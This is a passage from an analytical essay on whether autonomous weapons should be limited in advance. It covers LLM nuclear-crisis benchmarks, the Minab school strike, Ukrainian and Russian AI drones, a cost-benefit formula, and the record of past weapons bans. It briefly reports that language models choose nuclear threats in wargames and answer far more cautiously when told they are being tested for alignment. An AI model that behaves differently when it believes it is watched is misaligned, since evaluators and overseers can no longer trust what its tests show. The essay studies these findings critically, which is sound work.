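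Jensen and colleagues' much larger benchmark is less alarming. They put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises where nuclear weapons were an option, each model chose to use them in under 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. When models answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

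Tests may also make models look safer than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence to tell the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models. For most models, the factor that most affected the answers was the chance of success without the sentence and civilian deaths with it.

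We can't infer from any of these rates how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models had little information about the countries, and in some games they could win only by beating the other side. There has also never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to compare the rates with. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times precisely measures its bias without revealing that it is a bias, just as weighing a steak repeatedly does not reveal a thumb on the scale.

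Simulations are better evidence about reliability. Given the same facts, models gave different advice depending on a deadline, a language or chance variation between runs, and this alone is a reason not to let such a model make the decision. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

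### Military AI and open research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a professor at the US Army War College, argue that military AI also threatens the openness of civilian research, a harm that most discussions leave out. Fighter jets and airliners use different engines, but an army can use almost the same AI models as a hospital or an online shop. Governments that see every advance in civilian AI as a military asset have reason to control who may publish it, travel with it or sell it. Universities might move whole laboratories into classified work.

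There is also a legal danger. Armies may lawfully attack civilian property that makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that it is unclear how this rule applies to data centers, shared models or the people who maintain them.

Some of this has already happened, since governments restrict exports of advanced AI chips. The rest is mainly a forecast, and the study does not measure how much research has been lost. These restrictions would not be a catastrophe, because governments can lift secrecy rules. But they are relevant to the claim that limits on weapons reduce innovation, since an arms race without limits could bring secrecy and export controls to researchers who never worked on weapons.

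The proposals, which are narrower than a general ban, include a binding prohibition on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a ban on AI systems that give orders to soldiers, and common standards for testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a standing international forum to revise the standards, because a fixed treaty would fall behind the technology. They would also apply extra oversight to any system that relies on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice.

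### How likely is any of this?

Skeptics can fairly say that the documented harm has so far been local. The Patriot batteries killed three airmen, and errors in Ukraine and Gaza have killed civilians without setting off a wider war. Exaggerated forecasts are also common, and RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) argues that they have too much influence on the debate.

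Commanders also have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. A weapon that kills their own soldiers or starts a war they did not want is no use to them, and most autonomous weapons in service still have someone watching. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which armies hand everything to machines, but it is weaker when an enemy is jamming communications or seems about to strike first, because giving up control may then look safer. Players in RAND's game deliberately changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. Payne cites survey experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if it relies on an automated system, because people have less control over it.

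Nobody has a defensible probability for any of the five chains. If a chain has five steps that must all happen, and each has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of happening. If each step has a 10% chance, the whole chain has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Either set of guesses could seem reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of about 3,000. Armies could narrow the range by publishing how often their systems misidentify targets in exercises, how often operators have to intervene and how long they take to do so, but they generally keep this information secret.

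## Do the dangers of autonomous weapons outweigh the cost of limiting them?

Limiting autonomous weapons could also lead to deaths, because such weapons might spare soldiers, stop incoming drones or make fewer mistakes than people do. The fourth condition for an advance rule is that the harm from limiting the weapons is not itself ruinous.

The harm from limiting autonomous weapons depends heavily on the limit. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would take away the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, and sailors would probably die. The ICRC's much narrower proposal would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, and would allow the rest to be used only against military objects in places without civilians. Several of the usual arguments against limits are strong objections to the broad ban but much weaker objections to the ICRC's proposal.

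### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots will never be perfectly ethical but could behave better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also avoid what Arkin calls scenario fulfillment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites this as a possible reason the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

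Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes partly from a 2006 US Surgeon General's survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged property. About 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

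These figures are disturbing, but some of the advantages Arkin lists belong to any unmanned weapon. A remotely flown drone does not need to protect itself either, and its camera can record a crime as well as a robot's could. A limit that still allowed remote control would keep those benefits, though Arkin objects that killing from a great distance can numb people to what they are doing. Only speed and the absence of emotion depend on autonomy. The absence of emotion keeps a machine from taking revenge, but it can also be dangerous, because the machine will never refuse an order to massacre civilians.

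Many civilian deaths have little to do with rage or panic. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, who advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, as saying that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." A robot feels neither rage nor panic, but it will still attack a school that it has wrongly classified as a barracks.

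Arkin acknowledged that engineers still needed software that could tell fighters from civilians better than people can, a way to turn the law into rules a machine can apply, and a clear answer to who is responsible when the machine kills. He wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. Although he is the best-known advocate of ethical robots, he has also suggested a temporary halt on developing some classes of these weapons, for at least ten years with a review after five.

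*Robots and Respect*, a philosophical reply to Arkin, concludes that the theory behind calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have claimed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. This objection is moral, whereas Arkin's argument depends on how the weapons affect casualties.

### Soldiers' lives and jammed radios

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its armed forces want to replace people at the front with machines. In 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian casualties. Such ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, and soldiers did not have to carry out those missions.

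Most of this benefit doesn't depend on autonomy. In a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people drove the ground robots by remote control. Neither version of the limit would forbid that, because a person still chooses each target.

The need to resist jamming is a better argument for autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have some reason to be optimistic. It reports that self-steering drones hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that depend on a radio link and a skilled pilot. Commanders can often use one or two drones for a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. The Decoder reports that one company sells a navigation module for $50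 to $100. Soldiers can learn to use the new systems in half an hour to a day.

But at that time a person still decided whether to attack, and software took over on the final approach, when jamming is worst. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* likewise describes earlier AI-guided drones whose pilots had to confirm the target. So most of the measured improvement came from a kind of autonomy that even the narrow proposal would allow.

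A limit on autonomous weapons would put an army at a disadvantage when the enemy cuts the link between drone and pilot before the pilot has found a target. Suppose a drone hits 75% of the time once its pilot has chosen a target, but jamming prevents the pilot from choosing one on 30% of flights. A drone that isn't allowed to choose its own target then succeeds on about 53% of flights. If a fully autonomous drone could still hit a valid target on 40% of the jammed flights, it would succeed on about 65%. An army under the limit would need roughly a quarter more drones to do the same damage, which is expensive but bearable. If jamming blocked 90% of flights, it would need almost six times as many. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Armies can also counter jamming in other ways, such as with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, though the cable limits their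 range.

Full autonomy has risks of its own. An expert interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He says a drone that flies 200 kilometers by itself could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

Defense against mass drone attack is the strongest military argument for autonomy, because people cannot aim at hundreds of targets at once. Ukraine stopped 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones in September, according to Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), which also says that Russia plans to spend $12 billion to make more of them. A month later, some Ukrainian units reported stopping around 80%, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). The two figures may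 not be comparable, since the second covers only some units, and neither measures autonomy's contribution. Restrictions on American satellite services also exposed Ukraine's dependence on foreign technology, giving it another reason to want weapons that work without a satellite link.

The narrow proposal allows automatic defenses at sea, but if governments applied its restriction to places without civilians literally, a city under attack could not use them. Although falling debris can kill people, an unstopped drone can too. A sensible treaty would exempt weapons that can attack only incoming drones and missiles, which would preserve most of the defensive benefit.

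### Has autonomy killed more civilians or fewer?

No good evidence exists either way. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per attack for autonomous and piloted weapons, in similar places and against similar targets. Armies have the records to attempt this comparison for some systems but have not published one. Lewis told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations that involve AI, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

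There is one documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone that picked its own aim point. On July 6, 2026, a Molniya drone launched toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three, including a 19-year-old student. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the operators left the final target to software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks.

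The evidence that no pilot chose the final target is unusually good. The drones in the group sent no radio traffic, and their makers had not encrypted the computer modules, so investigators could see what kinds of objects the software looked for. Ukraine encrypts its own modules, and Russia will presumably learn to do the same.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a drone that fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose its exact target. Under the American directive it might count only as semi-autonomous, since operators had picked the gas station. The case is also weaker evidence about machine judgment than it seems, because people chose to attack a civilian gas station, and the victims died because the drone failed to clear a building, which also happens with piloted drones. But a rule that limited autonomous weapons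 to targets that are military by nature would have forbidden the attack.

Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine has used such weapons too, and that its quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If that is right, autonomous weapons have already attacked people, though experts quoted in other reports in August still considered this unconfirmed.

### The school in Minab

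On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the school's destruction. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures showed that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017 and that it had a soccer pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the database.

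Planners put the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists, which used to take hours, took minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

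Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised the alarm, but one person could have checked few targets. If a careful review takes half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in a little over six working days, while one would need about three months.

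Minab was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Dario Amodei, whose company's Claude model is part of Maven, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played. He thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had held, and he called the strike an illustration of why it matters (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*).

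The strike illustrates at least as well why the principle is not enough. If a person did decide, the safeguard was in place and more than 150 people died anyway. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the software gives them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warns that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which they can hardly do if the same database is their only source.

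Human control is a safeguard only when the person approving a target has time, an independent source of information and the authority to refuse. Governments could check for some of this by recording how long each approval took and how many recommendations people rejected. If officers approved 1,000 targets in a row, either the list was nearly perfect or the review was not catching its errors.

Removing people from the decision would not have corrected the database, and a missile choosing its own target from the same records would have hit the same school. The strike is therefore a weak argument against a treaty that requires human control, though opponents of limits might use it as one. UN investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and a commander can fail in that duty only if the law still places it on people.

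Minab does support part of Arkin's case. Palantir has since added software to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. The software's tireless checking is meant to prevent strikes. No limit on autonomous weapons would rule it out, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such tools.

### Rivals who do not hold back

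Amodei told Bloomberg that he supported making the United States more effective militarily because strength deters wars. This is the usual argument for any powerful weapon, and it is sometimes correct. If a country gave up autonomous weapons while its rival kept them, the rival might be more willing to attack. Losing that war could be as bad as the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent, in which case the limit would fail the fourth condition.

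A Russian drone called the V2U gives this argument some support. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian engineers who examined one found no parts that would let an operator control it. V2Us carried enough computing power to run AI software and chose their own targets in battle. Groups of them coordinated by recognizing visual markings on one another. The V2U has been in combat since February 2025, and its computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, comes in versions that start at $249.

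Autonomy does not necessarily decide wars. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in little more than a month. By July, according to sources quoted by Axios, the American commander was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but the war shows that an army can attack much faster without getting closer to winning.

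If the rules allow research, a country can also make it less dangerous to hold back alone by keeping tested target-selection software in reserve, ready to load onto its drones if an enemy breaks the rules. It would then have to catch up only in production and training. Every other government could do the same, so all of them would stay close to having the weapons they had agreed not to use. Such restraint is fragile in a crisis but probably better than none. The case for it is weakest for a country already under invasion and heavy jamming, and Ukraine could reasonably say that it cannot wait for Russia to agree.

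### Rules that grow with the technology

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2013) propose gradually evolving codes of conduct, based on the existing law of war, as an alternative to a ban. They write that even a ban that worked would trade the risks of autonomous weapons for other risks. If automation could make attacks more precise, giving it up would also kill people. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might bring. They also accept that these weapons may need special regulation.

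The argument about research is persuasive, as the history of recombinant DNA suggests. The narrow proposal is mostly compatible with that argument, because it forbids certain weapons and uses but would still allow much work on sensors, testing and better recognition of civilians.

The case for letting rules evolve has held up less well. Anderson (2017) asked why governments felt such urgency about "merely hypothetical" weapons when cyberweapons were already in use and spreading. The Russian drones justify that urgency. The Heritage Foundation, which opposes a ban, quotes a 2014 article in which Anderson, Waxman and Daniel Reisner described a "unique (although probably short-lived) opportunity" to write rules before armies fielded the weapons. They were right that it would be short-lived, and governments still disagree about what the law of war requires of these weapons.

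Developing standards also requires published evidence, which the genetic engineering guidelines had. Armies keep most of their evidence secret, and nine months after Minab the Pentagon had not released its own inquiry. With this secrecy, each army will develop its standards separately, and probably in whatever direction its generals find useful. Anderson and Waxman's approach would be much stronger if governments had to disclose serious errors, and a treaty could require that without banning anything.

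### A break-even calculation

A simple formula helps to weigh the two sides. A limit is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the yearly chance that autonomous weapons cause a catastrophe, L is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, r is the share of the risk that the limit removes, and C is the number of lives the limit costs each year. All numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose limiting autonomous weapons leads to 2,000 more deaths a year, as it could if the weapons would have saved a tenth of the 20,000 people who die in a year of some war. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill 5 million people and the limit removes a fifth of the risk. The limit then saves more lives than it loses, on average, only if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it exceeds 2,000 / (0.2 × 5,000,000), or 0.2%. If the limit removes only a fiftieth of the risk, that chance must exceed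 2%. Over 20 years, a yearly chance of 0.2% adds up to about 4%, and one of 2% to about 33%.

| Limit | Lives lost per year (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Yearly chance needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, and the main powers join | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Broad, and they stay out | 2,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Narrow, and the main powers join | 200 | 0.1 | 0.04% |
| Narrow, and they stay out | 200 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

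The narrow limit does better here even though it removes only half as much of the risk, because it gives up only a tenth as many lives. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, but it matches the evidence from Ukraine, where most of the measured gains came from drones whose targets a person had chosen.

The formula counts only lives and treats every death alike. Someone who thinks 5 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years should accept a limit at a lower p. The formula also leaves out how losses and benefits are divided among countries. A country that holds back bears most of C itself, while everyone benefits from the smaller chance of war, so a limit can be good for the world and still look like a net loss to each government.

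Neither side knows p, and few people doubt that a war between major powers could kill millions. Arkin's argument is about C, and he may be right, but nobody has yet shown that autonomous weapons save civilians. The dispute is mainly about r. Opponents say that Russia and others would ignore a treaty, which would push r toward zero. If restraint by one side tempted the other to attack, r would be negative and no value of p could justify the limit. Supporters expect enough countries to join, or to feel bound by the example, to make a difference. In the table, a tenfold fall in r weakens the case for a limit as much as a tenfold fall in the danger itself, so supporters would gain more by showing that a treaty would bind the countries that matter than by describing a worse catastrophe.

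## Do weapons bans agreed in advance hold, and do they hurt civilian technology?

A limit on autonomous weapons removes little of the danger if the countries most likely to misuse them ignore it. Governments have been trying to ban weapons before armies use them widely since at least 1868, when they agreed not to use certain exploding bullets. Their record helps test the third condition for an advance rule, that it lowers the risk, and shows what happened to the civilian industries that relied on the same science.

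### Bombs from balloons and gas from canisters

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. According to ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, the promise bound them only in wars against one another. Armies had used balloons on a small scale and could barely steer them, so governments gave up little by agreeing. By the time the promise lapsed in 1905, powered flight had begun. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* records that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the 1907 renewal.

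A month into the First World War, a German zeppelin bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany had not joined the renewal of the balloon ban, so the raid did not break it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to restrain weapons since antiquity, class the ban as short-lived. A separate 1907 rule against bombing undefended towns also failed to hold. Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, arguing that the city was defended.

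The governments had restricted dropping explosives but not flying, and aviation did not suffer. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, while the original declaration was in force, and a German company was carrying passengers in zeppelins before the war.

The 1899 conference also banned gas shells, which no army had yet used in battle. The ban, as reproduced in Chest of Books' *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, covers only projectiles whose "sole purpose" is to spread harmful gas. On April 22, 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that a canister is not a projectile. Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. The warring armies later used 66 million gas shells, and gas killed about 90,000 people, less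 than 1% of the war's dead.

Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical. The declaration did not restrict the chemical industry, which is one reason Germany could obtain so much chlorine to use as a weapon.

Governments banned the use of gas again in 1925, without the earlier loophole. The major powers did not use it against one another in the Second World War, although they held tens of thousands of tons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this less to the treaty than to generals knowing by then that gas would bring retaliation without winning battles. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with.

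### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Several countries had already made such weapons, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty while secretly building a huge new weapons program, which continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

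The convention provides for no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that decades of negotiation have not produced a way to check compliance because many companies and governments do biological research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has both peaceful and hostile uses.

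Most members seem to have complied, but widespread compliance reduces the risk of a catastrophe less than it would reduce an ordinary harm. If 100 countries give up a weapon that could start a pandemic and another builds it in bulk, the danger has not fallen by 99%.

Civilian biology flourished under the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits work on dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes. Biologists made the first recombinant bacteria a year after the signing, and the rules that briefly restricted their work came from the Asilomar meeting, not from the treaty. The treaty placed almost no burden on laboratories, partly because nobody inspected them.

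### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best example of checking an industry whose products have both peaceful and military uses, though it was not an advance ban, since armies had been stockpiling gas for decades. It is one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that required verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Governments have abandoned the other, which covered conventional forces in Europe.

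Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must destroy their chemical weapons, declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and admit OPCW inspectors. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in all, according to Indian Chemical News.

Chemical companies helped to make this workable. The British government consulted its industry intensively before the treaty took effect in 1997, according to guidance from DESNZ, the department that now administers the treaty in Britain. Inspectors had completed 3,000 visits to industrial sites by August 2015, and Diplomat Magazine (2015) quotes the director-general of their organization on the "key importance" of the industry's cooperation. They were then making 241 visits a year in more than 80 countries, an average of about three per country, though countries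 with large industries presumably received more. The chemical industry has kept growing, and inspections on that scale are unlikely to have slowed it much.

Inspections have been less effective against a government determined to cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Bashar al-Assad's forces used chemical weapons before and after joining. OPCW (2026) reported in April that more than 100 locations may have been part of the Syrian program and still need to be assessed and possibly declared. Its staff had visited 20 since March 2025, and in January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. The inspectors got this access only after Assad fell.

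### Blinding lasers

The closest precedent is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol had 111 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

Laser weapons designed to injure eyesight were close to production. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* reports that both China and the United States had been developing them. The Red Cross warned the negotiators that such a weapon would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export it on a large scale. A Chinese company made about 22 of one model, the ZM-87, before production stopped in 2000.

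Blinding lasers were cheap, which helped the case for banning them. At an expert meeting in 1991, participants estimated that rich countries would have these lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, after which terrorists and repressive governments would have them too. Armies could conclude that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The same argument applies to small autonomous drones, which are also cheap.

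*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reported that no party had broken the protocol banning these lasers and that no state had used one in war. The United States has since alleged that Russian, Chinese and North Korean forces may have used ZM-87 lasers. Those allegations are disputed, and nothing suggests that any army regularly uses lasers to blind people.

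Many governments supported the protocol only on the condition that it would not restrict other lasers. The United States wanted to keep those for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. Sweden, a leading supporter, said that no modern army would accept a limit on laser technology in general. The final text does not prohibit blindness that a lawful laser causes as a side effect.

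Human Rights Watch notes that after the ban on blinding lasers, laser-guided weapons kept improving and laser eye surgery became routine. The group was campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons when it wrote this, and continued growth doesn't prove that the ban held nothing back. But it is hard to name a civilian product that would need a weapon designed to destroy eyesight. The ban was also easier to accept because, as with CFCs, there was an alternative. Engineers could still work on "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily.

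### Why some bans last

Scharre and Lamberth explain why some bans hold and others fail by looking at how much states want a ban and how practical it is. The most important factor is military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the countries that had both kept their nuclear weapons because those weapons could decide a war.

A ban also needs a line that soldiers can recognize in battle, such as "no gas." In the Second World War, governments at first spared cities, then widened the list of permitted targets until they were burning whole districts. The CCW's original rules on landmines, which allowed mines in marked fields, also failed badly. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

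Restraint also depends on each side believing that the other would retaliate in kind, and on each being able to see whether the other is complying. Suppose a country gains 3 units a month by secretly breaking a ban, then loses a total of 30 when its rival finds out and does the same. The country gains overall only if its cheating stays secret for more than ten months. If satellites would reveal the cheating within two months, the country has no reason to start.

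The table applies these factors to the bans above. The entries are rough judgments.

| Ban | Military value | Clear line | Retaliation in kind likely | Means of checking | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Low at first, then high | Yes | Yes, once both sides had aircraft | Raids are visible | No |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | No | Yes, but neither side knew what gas could do | Use is visible | No |
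| Use of gas, 1925 | Modest | Yes | Yes, between major powers | Use is visible | Mostly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Doubtful | Yes | Rarely | None | Mostly, with one vast violation |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Modest | Yes | Rarely | Inspectors | Mostly, except Syria and a few others |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, given dazzlers | Yes | Yes | No inspectors | Apparently |

Whether a promise is legally binding seems to matter little. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists neutron bombs and debris-causing anti-satellite weapons among the weapons states have held back from without a formal agreement.

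One weakness of this explanation is that a weapon's military value is hard to judge separately from the ban on it. Armies stop improving weapons they have given up, so an abandoned weapon may look less useful than it could have become. Six cases are also too few to show which of so many factors mattered most.

Japan's limits on firearms lasted while no rival tested them, but they left the country with outdated weapons. From 1607 the Tokugawa government moved the country's gunsmiths to one city and approved almost no orders except its own. Firearms nearly disappeared for 250 years, and the development of guns and cannon stopped. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 with 64-pounder guns, the coastal cannons facing it were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

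### Would a ban on autonomous weapons last?

Crootof drew on her own research and a similar study by Sean Watts to list twelve traits that help a weapons ban succeed. Only one, an active campaign by civil society, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons were already in use and could do things that no other weapon could, and violations of a ban would be very hard to identify. Human Rights Watch had argued that their revolutionary nature made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that this same quality makes states unwilling to give them up.

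She was right about a ban on all autonomous weapons. A ban limited to machines that select and attack people is easier to defend by her criteria, because it is narrow and because an army can often use a piloted drone instead. But a piloted drone is a poor substitute under heavy jamming, so even the narrow ban would hamper armies more than the ban on blinding lasers did.

The line between permitted and forbidden drones is also less clear, because the two may differ only in their software. A drone programmed to attack trucks will also kill their drivers, and a small change to its target profile could make it attack people on foot.

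Treaty language can make this worse. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have argued ever since about white phosphorus, which burns people but is classified by armies as a smoke screen. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), by the lawyer Natalie Nunn, recommends rules about what a system may do, where, and under whose control. Under such rules, a maker could not exempt a drone by calling it semi-autonomous. This is good advice, but it makes the rule longer and so harder to apply in battle.

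Timing may matter as much as wording. ICRC (2019), a post on the Red Cross's law blog, argued that states are most likely to accept a ban when they expect the weapon to arrive soon, and called this period the "viability window". That fits the history of blinding lasers. Russian drones that choose their own targets suggest that the window for autonomous weapons is closing or has already closed.

The post also argued that a treaty without the United States and Russia would still stigmatize the weapons. The landmine ban partly supports this. Neither country joined, nor did China, but other states removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. In 2014 the United States promised to stop using them outside the Korean Peninsula, but it dropped that promise in 2020. The Lieber Institute article notes that several European countries announced or pursued withdrawal in 2025, as the threat from Russia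 grew. Stigma seems to restrain countries that feel safe much more than those that expect an invasion.

### Checking what the software does

Inspectors can count missiles but cannot see an algorithm from outside. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with a problem that nuclear inspectors solved. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike, and a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument does the same for AI, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have not yet found evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

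One proposal is to inspect the weapons and their code. If 5% of a country's drones carried a forbidden program, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the country could remove the program before the visit and reload it the next day, so Scharre and Lamberth consider inspections a weak solution until someone solves this problem. They suggest monitoring software continuously or building the limits into hardware. Governments may also refuse access because inspectors could discover weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

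Limits on a weapon's design don't require inspectors to examine its software. The 1987 treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, because range was easier to check than warhead type. Scharre and Lamberth mention the equivalent for drones, which is to ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. No army would accept this now that drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Requiring a radio link would be less drastic, but an observer could not tell an autonomous drone that emits no radio signal from one whose pilot controls it through a fiber-optic cable.

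Tests and logs could help hold armies accountable. The Lieber Institute article proposes that armies test their weapons, record where they used them and with what settings, and share information after an attack that harms civilians. It takes the idea from the CCW's protocol on unexploded munitions, which sets duties for after the fighting. A log could show whether a pilot approved a strike. But the army under suspicion holds the log and could alter it, and an exploding drone may destroy its own copy. Investigators learned what software the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack used only because the makers had not encrypted it.

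Inspections after incidents require access for outsiders, which was also the obstacle in Syria. They would work best for governments that want to show they did nothing wrong. They could also calm a crisis if two rivals agreed in advance to exchange data after an accident, because a government that can show its machine malfunctioned is less likely to face retaliation.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help build better tools for inspection and monitoring. They suggest that countries agree on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data and logs, to open to inspection, and use methods that keep the rest private. They also propose monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI, with safeguards against tampering. Limits on computing power for all AI could damage innovation and privacy, so they would limit only military systems. They hypothesize that computing power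 may predict danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and leave this for researchers to test.

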